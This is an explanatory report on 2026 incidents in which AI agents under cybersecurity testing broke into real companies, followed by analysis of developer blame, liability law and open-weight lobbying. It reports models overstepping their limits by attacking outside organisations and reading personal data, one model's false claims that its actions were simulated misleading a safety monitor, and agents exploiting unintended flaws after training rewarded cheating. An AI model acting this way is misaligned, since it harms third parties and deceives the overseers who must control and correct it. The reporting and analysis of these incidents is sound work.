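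Anthropic also reassured readers that newer models do better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave the starting rate, which OpenAI did not do when it reported a 100-fold improvement. A rate of about a third is still worrying, though Anthropic warned that the rates depend heavily on how its researchers built the simulation.

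### The breach the first scan missed

Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach in the same post. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering records for METR, the outside research group that had also examined the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

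In this breach, the model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the abort command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its own test software. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into an outside organisation's machine and read someone's personal information. Anthropic considers this the least worrying of the four breaches because the model kept trying to stop. The open connection was only one of the human errors in this breach, and Irregular was not responsible for the broken abort command.

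The September post did not persuade everyone that the models were at fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a problem in "the evaluation supply chain" rather than four separate model failures, because one contractor had built all the tests. This view, that the test environment misled the models, is close to the position Anthropic had just given up.

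The supply-chain explanation correctly describes how the models reached the internet, but Anthropic's reruns suggest that the choice of model also mattered in the attacks. When Anthropic replayed the point where Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, Mythos 5 declined to go ahead in about 23% of reruns, while Opus 5 declined in all of them. The reruns covered only this step, and Opus 5 was continuing another model's work, so they don't prove that it would have behaved well throughout.

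Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the breaches. One monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when researchers hid the model's chain of thought, but only about 1% when the monitor could read it. Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated had misled the monitor, much as they had misled Anthropic in July.

METR agreed to investigate all four breaches. Its 5 November report on Anthropic's use of AI in research was separate from that investigation, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

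### Meta, Google and the same contractor

Meta gave a much shorter explanation. On 5 August, Mann reported in The Information (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*) that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed a breach later that day. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", which had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet" (CNN, reproduced in Willison, 2026). According to CTV News, Meta also said that it was investigating and that its model had exploited a security flaw much as other companies' models had.

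Meta explained how the model got online, but not why it attacked a real company once it was there. The comparison with other companies also makes the breach sound like a known problem with the tests. Irregular said the incident involved no escape from a sealed environment and no sophisticated attack, IBM reported. That makes the model sound less alarming, but it also makes the open connection look more important in a test that Irregular had built.

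Google took longer to acknowledge that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, again during tests by Irregular. Irregular told Google in late July, and Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Gemini guessed a password in one case and found login details in public files in the other two.

Google had made sure the three companies Gemini hacked knew about it, but didn't think it needed to tell the public because Gemini had done no damage, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also said its safety checks had worked as intended. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* adds that the company did not regard the behaviour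 as misalignment.

Google's explanation depends on what Gemini believed. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had entered websites "it thought were part of the test" and had stopped in all three instances. Google may be right. Hacking tests involve guessing passwords, and Gemini's record of stopping is better than Claude's. But Anthropic had withdrawn a very similar claim about Claude's beliefs nine days earlier, after testing it, and outsiders can't test Google's claim from a short press statement. It is also not obvious that safety checks worked as intended if the model stopped only after it had broken in.

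It is also unclear how much Irregular is to blame. The company told Axios that the same security issues caused the breaches at Google and other developers, and that it had fixed all the known problems on its side. But Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on the test procedures and safeguards. The source also said the tests were typically connected to the internet. If the source is right, Meta's statement is too simple, because a developer that wants an unusual arrangement has to make sure the contractor knows. Anthropic's July description of a "misunderstanding" with Irregular fits this account better.

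### Comparing the explanations

| Incident | Who launched the agent | Who disclosed it first | Cause the developer put first | Did it call the behaviour misaligned? | Did it blame a third party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 (Anthropic) | Hackers | Anthropic | Misuse | No | Yes, a Chinese state-sponsored group |
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | OpenAI, in a test | Hugging Face reported the attack, then OpenAI identified its agents | "Hyperfocused" models and an unknown software flaw | Not at first, but yes by August | Partly, because the flaw was in another company's software |
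| Three breaches disclosed in July (Anthropic) | Anthropic, in tests | Anthropic | A misconfigured test | Not in July, but yes from 31 August | Partly: it named Irregular but accepted a share of the blame |
| Fourth breach, disclosed in September (Anthropic) | Anthropic, in a test | Anthropic | A misconfigured test, with misaligned behaviour as a second failure | Yes | Partly: it cited an outside partner's test and its own faulty software |
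| Muse Spark breach (Meta) | Irregular, testing for Meta | The Information | Irregular's misconfiguration | Not in its statement | Yes, Irregular |
| Three Gemini breaches (Google) | Irregular, testing for Google | The Wall Street Journal | The model took real websites for part of the test | No, it denied this | Not directly, though it said its partner had changed its procedures |

None of the developers blamed a criminal or an open-weight model for the 2026 incidents, and doing so would have been false. But none began by blaming the model's own tendencies either. Meta blamed a contractor, a possibility missing from the original prediction. Blaming a contractor can be just as useful to a developer as blaming a criminal.

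OpenAI and Anthropic both moved towards explaining their incidents as misalignment within about six weeks. They may have done so out of honesty, or because both expected METR to examine their records. Anthropic found its fourth breach while preparing for METR. Their incidents may also have been worse than Google's. There are too few companies to separate these reasons reliably.

The table contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. All the Anthropic, Meta and Google breaches of 2026 arose from Irregular's tests, so one contractor's problems account for most of the rows. The Irish Times also links Irregular to the Hugging Face intrusion. The developers chose which records to search and, unless a reporter had already revealed an incident, what to publish. The Next Web notes that a legal duty to report incidents begins only when a company knows about them. A company that never searches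 its records therefore has nothing to report, and would look better in a table like this than one that searched 481 million records.

For an outbreak that a criminal started, the most useful comparison is between two of Anthropic's own investigations. In 2025, Claude accepted hackers' claim that they were authorised testers, and Anthropic called this manipulation. In 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 had hardly ever questioned whether it was allowed to attack a real company, and called this reckless. The models were different, and only in the 2025 case had hackers lied about their authority. But somebody had told the model something false in both cases, and Anthropic published a study of the model's judgement only for the 2026 case, which didn't involve a criminal.

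## Does blaming a criminal user reduce a developer's legal liability?

Blaming a criminal user may reduce the damages a developer owes in a US court, sometimes to nothing. But the argument works best when nobody could reasonably have expected the crime, and every published report of criminals using AI agents makes that harder to claim.

Suppose AI agents take over the computers that manage refrigeration in a frozen-food company's warehouses and use them to run more copies of themselves instead. Over a weekend, $50 million worth of food thaws. The company can't sue the agents because they are not legal persons, so it looks for a person or business to sue.

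### What the food company would have to prove

Its most obvious claim is negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. The details vary by state, but against a developer it would generally have to prove four things:

1. The developer owed it a duty of care. Companies usually owe one to anybody their own conduct might injure. Courts are more reluctant to make a company protect strangers from somebody else's crime, unless it helped create the danger or has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim.
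2. The developer breached that duty by doing something a reasonably careful developer would not have done, such as ignoring an alarm.
3. The breach caused the damage. The food would have stayed frozen if the developer had been careful, and the loss must also be the sort of harm that made the carelessness dangerous to begin with. Lawyers call this second requirement proximate cause.
4. The law compensates that kind of damage. Spoiled food qualifies, but money lost without injury to a person or property often doesn't. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims from businesses that had lost trade because of a gas leak near Los Angeles.

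The last requirement could defeat many claims by victims of AI agents. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face rebuilt servers, replaced its access keys and hired outside investigators (Voss, 2026, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*). This work cost money, but the intrusion caused no physical damage, and courts disagree about whether tampering with data counts as property damage.

### When a crime cuts off the claim

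A developer can dispute causation by arguing that a criminal's act was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier careless party of liability. In a 1910 Kentucky case, a railway let petrol escape into a street, and a man struck a match. The court held that the railway was liable if he had been lighting a cigar, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

Courts have since become less willing to excuse a careless party because someone else committed the crime. In 1970, a federal appeals court held a Washington landlord responsible when an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. The landlord had known about earlier crimes in the building and had let its security decline. Under the general rule in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, a crime does not relieve a careless party of liability if the likelihood of that crime is one of the hazards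 that made their conduct careless.

This rule is awkward for a company that sells an agent capable of hacking, because the most obvious hazard is that criminals will use it to hack. Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign and OpenAI's forecast about future attackers were useful to the public, but a later victim's lawyer could read them to a jury as evidence that the developers expected such crimes.

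Even if the crime was foreseeable, the food company would still have to prove that the developer was careless. A developer that checked its customers, watched for attacks and closed the criminal's account within an hour could win. Emphasizing how cleverly the criminal lied would therefore help a developer even if the court rejected the superseding cause argument, by making its safeguards look reasonable.

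The developer of a closed model can cut off a user's access, which makes it harder to argue that the user's crime was beyond its control. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended for several weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That emergency order didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable. But a developer can hardly claim it was unaware of the danger if it lets a user continue after a victim has identified him as dangerous.

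### The misuse defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*

The food company might also sue under strict product liability, which applies when a defective product causes injury, even if its maker took care. Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Ordinary misuse may still reduce what the maker owes if the claimant was partly at fault.

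OpenAI raised misuse in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which concerns the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine in April 2025. His parents claim that ChatGPT encouraged him. According to *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, they are suing under both strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and a failure to warn.

In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It cited risk factors that had existed for years before he used the chatbot, and wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). It also argued that, if anything could count as a cause, Raine's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm (quoted in Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*).

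Defence lawyers usually plead every defence they might need, because they can lose the ones they leave out, so it would be a mistake to read too much into that list. "Unforeseeable" is the hardest defence on it to support. If ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help on more than 100 occasions, that may show care, but it also suggests that OpenAI had foreseen conversations like his.

The filing shows that a company can speak differently in court and in public. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI promised to handle such cases "with care, transparency, and respect". The post does not contradict the filing, but readers who want to know whom a developer blames should read both.

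No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence in *Raine*. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate the case with other suits against OpenAI, 12 in all, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, filed three more suits in October. The families were still pursuing their cases when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) on 1 December.

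Raine harmed nobody else, so his case is a poor guide to what happens when a user commits a crime against strangers. Three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died, are a better guide. One of them alleges that ChatGPT failed to recognise the threat from its conversations with the accused gunman. On 21 October, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss all three. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company argued that chatbots are not liable when people use factual information to commit crimes, and that ChatGPT is not a product.

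If courts accept that ChatGPT is not a product, OpenAI will not need a misuse defence against strict product liability. The argument that a chatbot only provides information would help less after an agent outbreak, because an agent can break into computers itself instead of leaving a person to commit the crime.

Other recent cases offer little guidance on who pays for a user's crime. In April, a federal judge let a suit proceed over a man who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, but the ruling concerned whether a similar state-court case should displace the federal one (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths*, 2026). On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis,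 *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). By early December, nobody appeared to have publicly sued or charged a developer over the agent break-ins of 2026.

### Why "the model did it on its own" can help too

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. Its central offences apply only when somebody intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. If nobody ordered the agent to break in, prosecutors may find nobody who had that intent. A developer that says "our model did this and none of us wanted it to" is therefore offering a strong defence to a criminal charge, even though the statement sounds like a confession.

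One part of the CFAA covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company might fall under this provision by switching off a capable model's safeguards while leaving the model a route to the internet. Voss, a software developer rather than a lawyer, objects that the access must still be intentional, even if the damage is only reckless. The wording of the statute supports this objection.

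The precedents don't clearly cover a case like OpenAI's, in which nobody at the company chose to send agents into Hugging Face. Cohen and colleagues cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers. Morris hadn't meant to do damage, but he had meant his program to enter other people's machines. They also cite a case in which Porsche's remote software update had unintended effects on a car, but Porsche had sent the update deliberately.

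Amazon's suit against Perplexity, the maker of an AI browser, has the same limitation, because Perplexity wanted its agent to access Amazon. The browser entered customers' Amazon accounts with their permission, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. A judge granted an injunction against Perplexity, but an appeals court put it on hold. Alston & Bird point out that the judge treated the agent's conduct as an ordinary question of computer access and didn't require a person to have directed each visit.

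A company cannot always rely on ignorance as a defence, because courts can treat somebody who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it, a doctrine called wilful blindness. Alston & Bird add that evidence of ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change how a court sees an apparently unprompted break-in. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs before July, so prosecutors would ask which employees knew about them and what those employees understood.

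Victims of hacking can also bring civil claims under the CFAA, but only against someone who violated it. Congress also excluded claims for negligent software design, so the food company could not use the act to sue over careless training. Britain has a similar gap because the basic offence in its Computer Misuse Act requires intent. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) asks whether releasing a dangerous system through negligence or recklessness should also be an offence.

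If a developer identifies a criminal user, prosecutors may also prefer to charge that person rather than the developer. An executive order of June 2026 tells the US Attorney General to prioritise people who use AI to break into computers, which describes a fraudster with an agent much better than a company whose test went wrong. Voss recalls that when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors charged the safety driver and declined to charge Uber, although the company had disabled the car's factory emergency braking.

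### What California's AB 316 rules out

In civil cases, California bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 added this rule as Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

Few companies had tried this argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) mentions no defendant who had won with it. Its main example is Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 to the passenger the chatbot had misinformed.

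Under AB 316, the food company would still have to prove every part of its claim. The law also expressly lets a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. So a developer in California can still argue that a criminal caused the damage, or that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the model did.

AB 316 thus makes blaming a criminal user slightly more useful to a defendant, because it bars the defence that the model acted autonomously but still lets the defendant blame the user. The effect is probably small, since the autonomy defence already had a poor record. A bigger uncertainty is how courts will distinguish "the model acted autonomously", which a developer may not plead as a defence, from "we could not have predicted the model's behaviour", which it may support with evidence. If a misaligned agent caused the harm, both claims could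 rest on the same facts.

### What did ExploitGym make foreseeable?

The paper that introduced ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the Hugging Face intrusion, came out on 11 May 2026, two months before the intrusion. Its sixteen authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Voss, they reported that agents often looked for weaknesses other than the one in their task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 hidden strings, but only 120 counted because it obtained the other 90 through different flaws.

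Voss overstates the paper's findings when he describes it as "predicting exactly this behavior". Solving a task through a flaw other than the intended one is very different from leaving the test and breaking into another company. But a negligence claimant doesn't have to show that a developer foresaw the precise sequence of events. It is usually enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and the paper showed OpenAI that its agents would exploit weaknesses nobody had pointed them to. The company then gave more capable agents the same test with a narrow route to the internet.

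The paper also reports that OpenAI's normal safety filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of runs. In the remaining runs, the agent never got past looking around. In *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, Zick (2026) thinks that OpenAI's choice to run the July test without such filters, together with inadequate containment, starts to look like a failure to take reasonable care, and that negligence fits the intrusion better than the CFAA does.

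OpenAI can reasonably reply that a test of a model's most dangerous capabilities has to run without the filters. Any carelessness would then lie in failing to contain the model securely enough to make up for their absence. OpenAI's estimate that monitoring software would have raised the alarm before the breach also gives claimants some evidence on that point. It could help them prove both that a reasonable precaution existed and that it would have made a difference.

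What staff saw is probably stronger evidence of foreseeability than the paper. In *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja 2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, speculates that an employee might not have raised the alarm in May over an agent using an unauthorised message board because agents at the company were attempting such things all the time. If he is right, the fact that the behaviour was routine might excuse the employee, but it would make the company's position worse.

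After July, no large developer can easily claim such an escape is unimaginable. Mishcon de Reya make this point about the next organisation to lose control of an agent. An account that stresses how surprising the model's behaviour or the crime was is therefore most useful the first time.

### The new European rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, leaves less room for several arguments available in US courts. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, so a developer in Europe could not rely on OpenAI's argument from the Florida cases.

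If a defect and a criminal's act together caused the damage, the criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, although the manufacturer can try to recover money from the criminal. The victim still has to show a defect, so a developer could argue that its model was as safe as the public was entitled to expect and that the criminal alone was to blame. But courts judging a product's safety must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it, including some misuse.

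The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against a company that holds all the records. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has excluded this defence. The test is what anyone could have known, so a developer's own published incidents and those of other companies both count against it.

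The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a small model is probably exempt, but a company that gives away weights to attract paying customers may not be. A business that builds free software into a product it sells is also responsible for defects in that software.

None of this would help the food company, because only natural persons can claim under the directive and it doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the model was defective, a family whose home freezer failed could claim, and so could a patient injured by the agents' interference. The directive is also unlikely to cover a prototype like OpenAI's, which the company ran internally in the United States and never put on the market.

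### Who pays the 50 million dollars?

The food company's liability under US law depends on what investigators find. The last column below shows what a closed-model developer would most like to be able to claim.

| Finding | Likely defendant | What the food company must prove | Account that best suits the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal directed the developer's closed model | The criminal and the developer | The developer was careless in screening or monitoring users, and the crime was foreseeable | "He deceived us in a way nobody could have expected." |
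| A criminal directed another firm's open-weight model | The criminal, and possibly the firm that released the weights | To reach that firm, that its design or release was careless or defective | "It was not our model." |
| The closed model attacked the warehouses without any such instruction | The developer, and possibly the customer who ran it | Careless training or testing, or a defect in a model on sale | "Nobody could have foreseen this behaviour." |
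| The developer let the agents out through careless containment | The developer, and possibly a contractor | Reasonable barriers or monitoring would have stopped them | "They used an unknown flaw in somebody else's software." |

Suppose a jury assigns 80% of the responsibility for a $50 million economic loss to the criminal who used the closed model and 20% to the developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer owes $10 million. In California, defendants who share responsibility for an economic loss are each liable for all of it, so the developer might have to pay the full $50 million and then try to recover $40 million from a bankrupt criminal. If the court instead finds that the crime was a superseding cause, the developer owes nothing.

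Merely sharing the blame with a criminal who has no money therefore saves a developer nothing in California. To pay less, the developer has to persuade the court that the crime relieves it of all liability or that it was careful all along. Either argument gives it a reason to make the criminal look exceptional.

A finding that the agents ran on another firm's open-weight model helps the developer more and requires less argument. It removes the developer from the case, so whether the developer could have foreseen the crime no longer matters. But investigators can often determine which model the agents were running from seized servers and access logs. A developer that gave a false answer in court would risk much more than 50 million dollars.

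If the closed model misbehaved by itself or the developer failed to contain it, the developer may be the only defendant who can pay. It might still prefer a finding of misalignment to one of failed containment, because jurors can easily understand that too many agents shared a password but need experts to explain carelessness in training. OpenAI's August report would have made that carelessness easier to explain, because the company wrote that its training had rewarded cheating. A company guided only by its defence lawyers would probably not have published that.

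A developer has the strongest legal reason to blur what caused the harm when a criminal launches an agent that then does something he never wanted. Suppose the invoice fraudster had used a closed model, and his agent had taken over the warehouses for its own purposes. He intended to cheat small firms out of money, but the food thawed because of what the model did next. If the developer can present everything as one criminal scheme, it can argue that the crime was a superseding cause, but that argument becomes much weaker once investigators separate the fraud from the takeover.

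All of this matters only if somebody sues. Hugging Face is not publicly known to have sued, and its chief executive has said he believes OpenAI meant no harm. Gabriel Weil, another law professor at the University of Houston, notes that the usual practical obstacles to a suit are missing because OpenAI identified itself, described its choices in writing and could afford to pay.

Weil proposes making developers strictly liable for harm from frontier AI development, as the law already does for blasting with explosives. They would also have to carry insurance as soon as they start using a model internally. Under these rules, a developer would gain much less by looking careful or surprised, but it would still gain by showing that the agents had been running on somebody else's model.

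## What do closed-model developers gain if open-weight releases are blamed?

Blaming an open-weight model for an AI agent outbreak could help closed-model developers even if nobody sued, because lawmakers might respond by restricting open-weight models that compete with theirs. They therefore have a commercial reason to favour that explanation, but it is harder to show that they have acted on it. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic warned Washington about powerful open-weight models. Neither publicly asked for a ban, and OpenAI signed a letter opposing one.

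### Who pays for each remedy

An explanation for an outbreak usually suggests a remedy, and each remedy costs different people money.

| Accepted explanation | Likely remedy | Who pays most | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could recall an open-weight model | Limits on publishing weights | Developers that release weights, and businesses that build on them | Developers of closed models |
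| A criminal misused a closed model | Identity checks and closer monitoring of users | The closed-model developer and its honest customers | Developers whose models need no account |
| A closed model was misaligned | Changes to training, alignment tests, pauses | The model's developer, and others that train in similar ways | Competitors that the rules don't cover |
| The developer failed to contain its agents | Outside audits, stronger isolation, incident reports | The developer | Auditors and security firms |

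After the Hugging Face intrusion, limits on publishing weights would not have helped, because the agents ran on closed models inside OpenAI. The company paused some of its own training and bore the delay.

Closed-model developers could benefit financially from limits on open weights. In mid-July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the 27th. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that three independent rankings placed it third, second and first. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, says Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". If US businesses could no longer use such models, OpenAI and Anthropic would face less of that pressure.

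A rule can burden open-weight models more than closed ones without mentioning either. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that will help a user break into a power station. If a closed model fails the test, its developer can add a filter, check who its customers are and monitor what they do, then try again. These measures don't work for published weights, because people run the model on their own machines. Safeguards trained into the model may not last either, since Uren notes that researchers showed in May that they could quickly remove them from open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model would have to make it incapable of helping with the attack or keep the weights private.

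That difference in treatment may be justified, because the open model is harder to control. But a company could support this law because it wants safety or because it wants fewer competitors, so its support is weak evidence of either motive.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI published its main proposal, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), on 3 June, more than a month before the intrusion. It calls for a national framework based on existing state laws and for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. The centre would test the most capable models before release but could not block them, according to longform.social.

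On 15 July, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer also called for independent audits, incident reporting, strong security standards and whistleblower protection (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until five days later, so these requests were not a response to that discovery. The measures would have burdened OpenAI itself.

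OpenAI did have preferences about how heavy the burden should be. On 21 July, it endorsed a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts. Anthropic had backed a tougher version that required independent tests every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. The bill OpenAI endorsed had neither provision, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

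Anthropic explained its position on 27 July, in the statement where Amodei denied that it had ever advocated a ban. He asked for three other things:

1. Tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling.
2. Action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have used it to copy abilities from US models.
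3. Mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

The chip controls would make it harder for Chinese companies to train powerful models, whether or not they published the weights. Anthropic had wanted this for some time. In May, it argued that closing gaps in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies. Such a lead would also help Anthropic's business.

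The request about distillation drew the sharpest objection. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that it would effectively ban almost all Chinese open-weight models in the United States, because businesses will only build on models that keep improving. How true this is depends on how much those models owe to distillation, and Lambert thinks people exaggerate its effect. Uren reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. Ball's comment was inconvenient for his employer, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both pressed the government to act on distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

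Amodei's main argument about open-weight models was that they can be riskier than closed ones because developers can't easily monitor their use or maintain safeguards, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can fix the version everyone uses. If it has published the weights, it can release a fixed version but can't make anyone delete the old one.

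Amodei's opponents acknowledge in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find faults a single company would miss. Amodei replied that wide access might help attackers more, especially in biology, where somebody could spread a virus long before anyone could produce a vaccine.

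He also wrote that banning US businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about criminals and "would protect US AI companies from competition". Chief executives rarely point out how their own companies would profit from a policy. He was rejecting the policy, so the admission did him little harm, but it will be easy to quote if Anthropic ever changes its position.

### The warnings of 22 July

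On 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. It noted that closed-model developers stood to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones.

The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI was trying to change the subject. Kimi K3 had appeared only days earlier, and on 21 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he would look into whether Chinese models met US standards. The Axios article is about that dispute and doesn't mention Hugging Face. In it, an OpenAI spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to test new models quickly.

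The lobbying may also be much older than the intrusion. Uren cites a source close to the Trump administration who told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies ask for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. If this is true, the warnings could easily have coincided with the disclosure by chance, and the companies, or people close to them, would have been asking in private for something that Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated. But the source is anonymous, and "their allies" is vague. In an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an analyst named McGuire said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such, and that officials were worried about Chinese models, most of which happen to be open.

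OpenAI signed Microsoft's letter within days of the disclosure. That doesn't fit the theory that it wanted to blame open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies as signers and describes OpenAI as a later one.

### "Regulatory capture"

Regulatory capture happens when rules made for the public end up serving the firms they regulate. Critics had accused Anthropic of seeking it well before the summer of 2026.

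In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude for espionage, US senator Chris Murphy called for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, responded that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open-source competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. The same article quotes David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

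LeCun was right that limits on open-weight models would have been a poor response to that attack, because the hackers used a closed model. But their use of a closed model makes the report a strange choice for a campaign against open weights.

In July 2026, Sacks widened his accusation, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to eliminate open-source competition and preserve their "duopoly", according to Spyglass' *How to Lose AI in 10 Days*. In August, he repeated the charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic on a podcast, where the investor Gavin Baker also criticised Amodei. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting any company below a certain revenue or training budget. In the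 argument that followed, Sacks wrote that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans get driving licences, and that new models would have to wait for approval.

The exemptions matter because a test costs a small developer about as much as a large one. Suppose a test costs $2 million. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, so it would take in that much in about 15 minutes. For a start-up with $10 million in annual revenue, the test would cost a fifth of that revenue. If the law exempts the start-up, Sacks's objection mostly no longer applies to it. The objection still applies to a company like Moonshot, which gives its models' weights away but whose models are too capable for an exemption.

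Queues for testing could also leave open-weight models further behind. Uren reports that the UK AI Security Institute found in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. That gap would stay the same if every new model waited three months for a test. It would widen if open-weight models waited longer or failed more often, as they might for the reason given in the power station example.

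In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya says that capability-based tests with exemptions for smaller developers are the right structure and a genuine attempt to answer the charge of regulatory capture. But it notes that a rich company can absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team, and says that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. The last point is persuasive whatever Amodei's motives, because a small change to a threshold could determine whether a competitor may publish its next model.

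### The critics have interests too

Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and it would like more customers that, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, aren't designing their own chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign the letter, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Replit, another signatory, saves money when it can choose a cheaper model. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers on which many businesses run open-weight models, and Hugging Face hosts the models.

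LeCun worked for a company that had given away the weights of its Llama models. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and start-ups often build on open-weight models because they are cheap. Lambert's newsletter covers open models, and his company, Interconnects AI, signed the letter. Even Mishcon de Reya says it uses open-weight models for some of its work.

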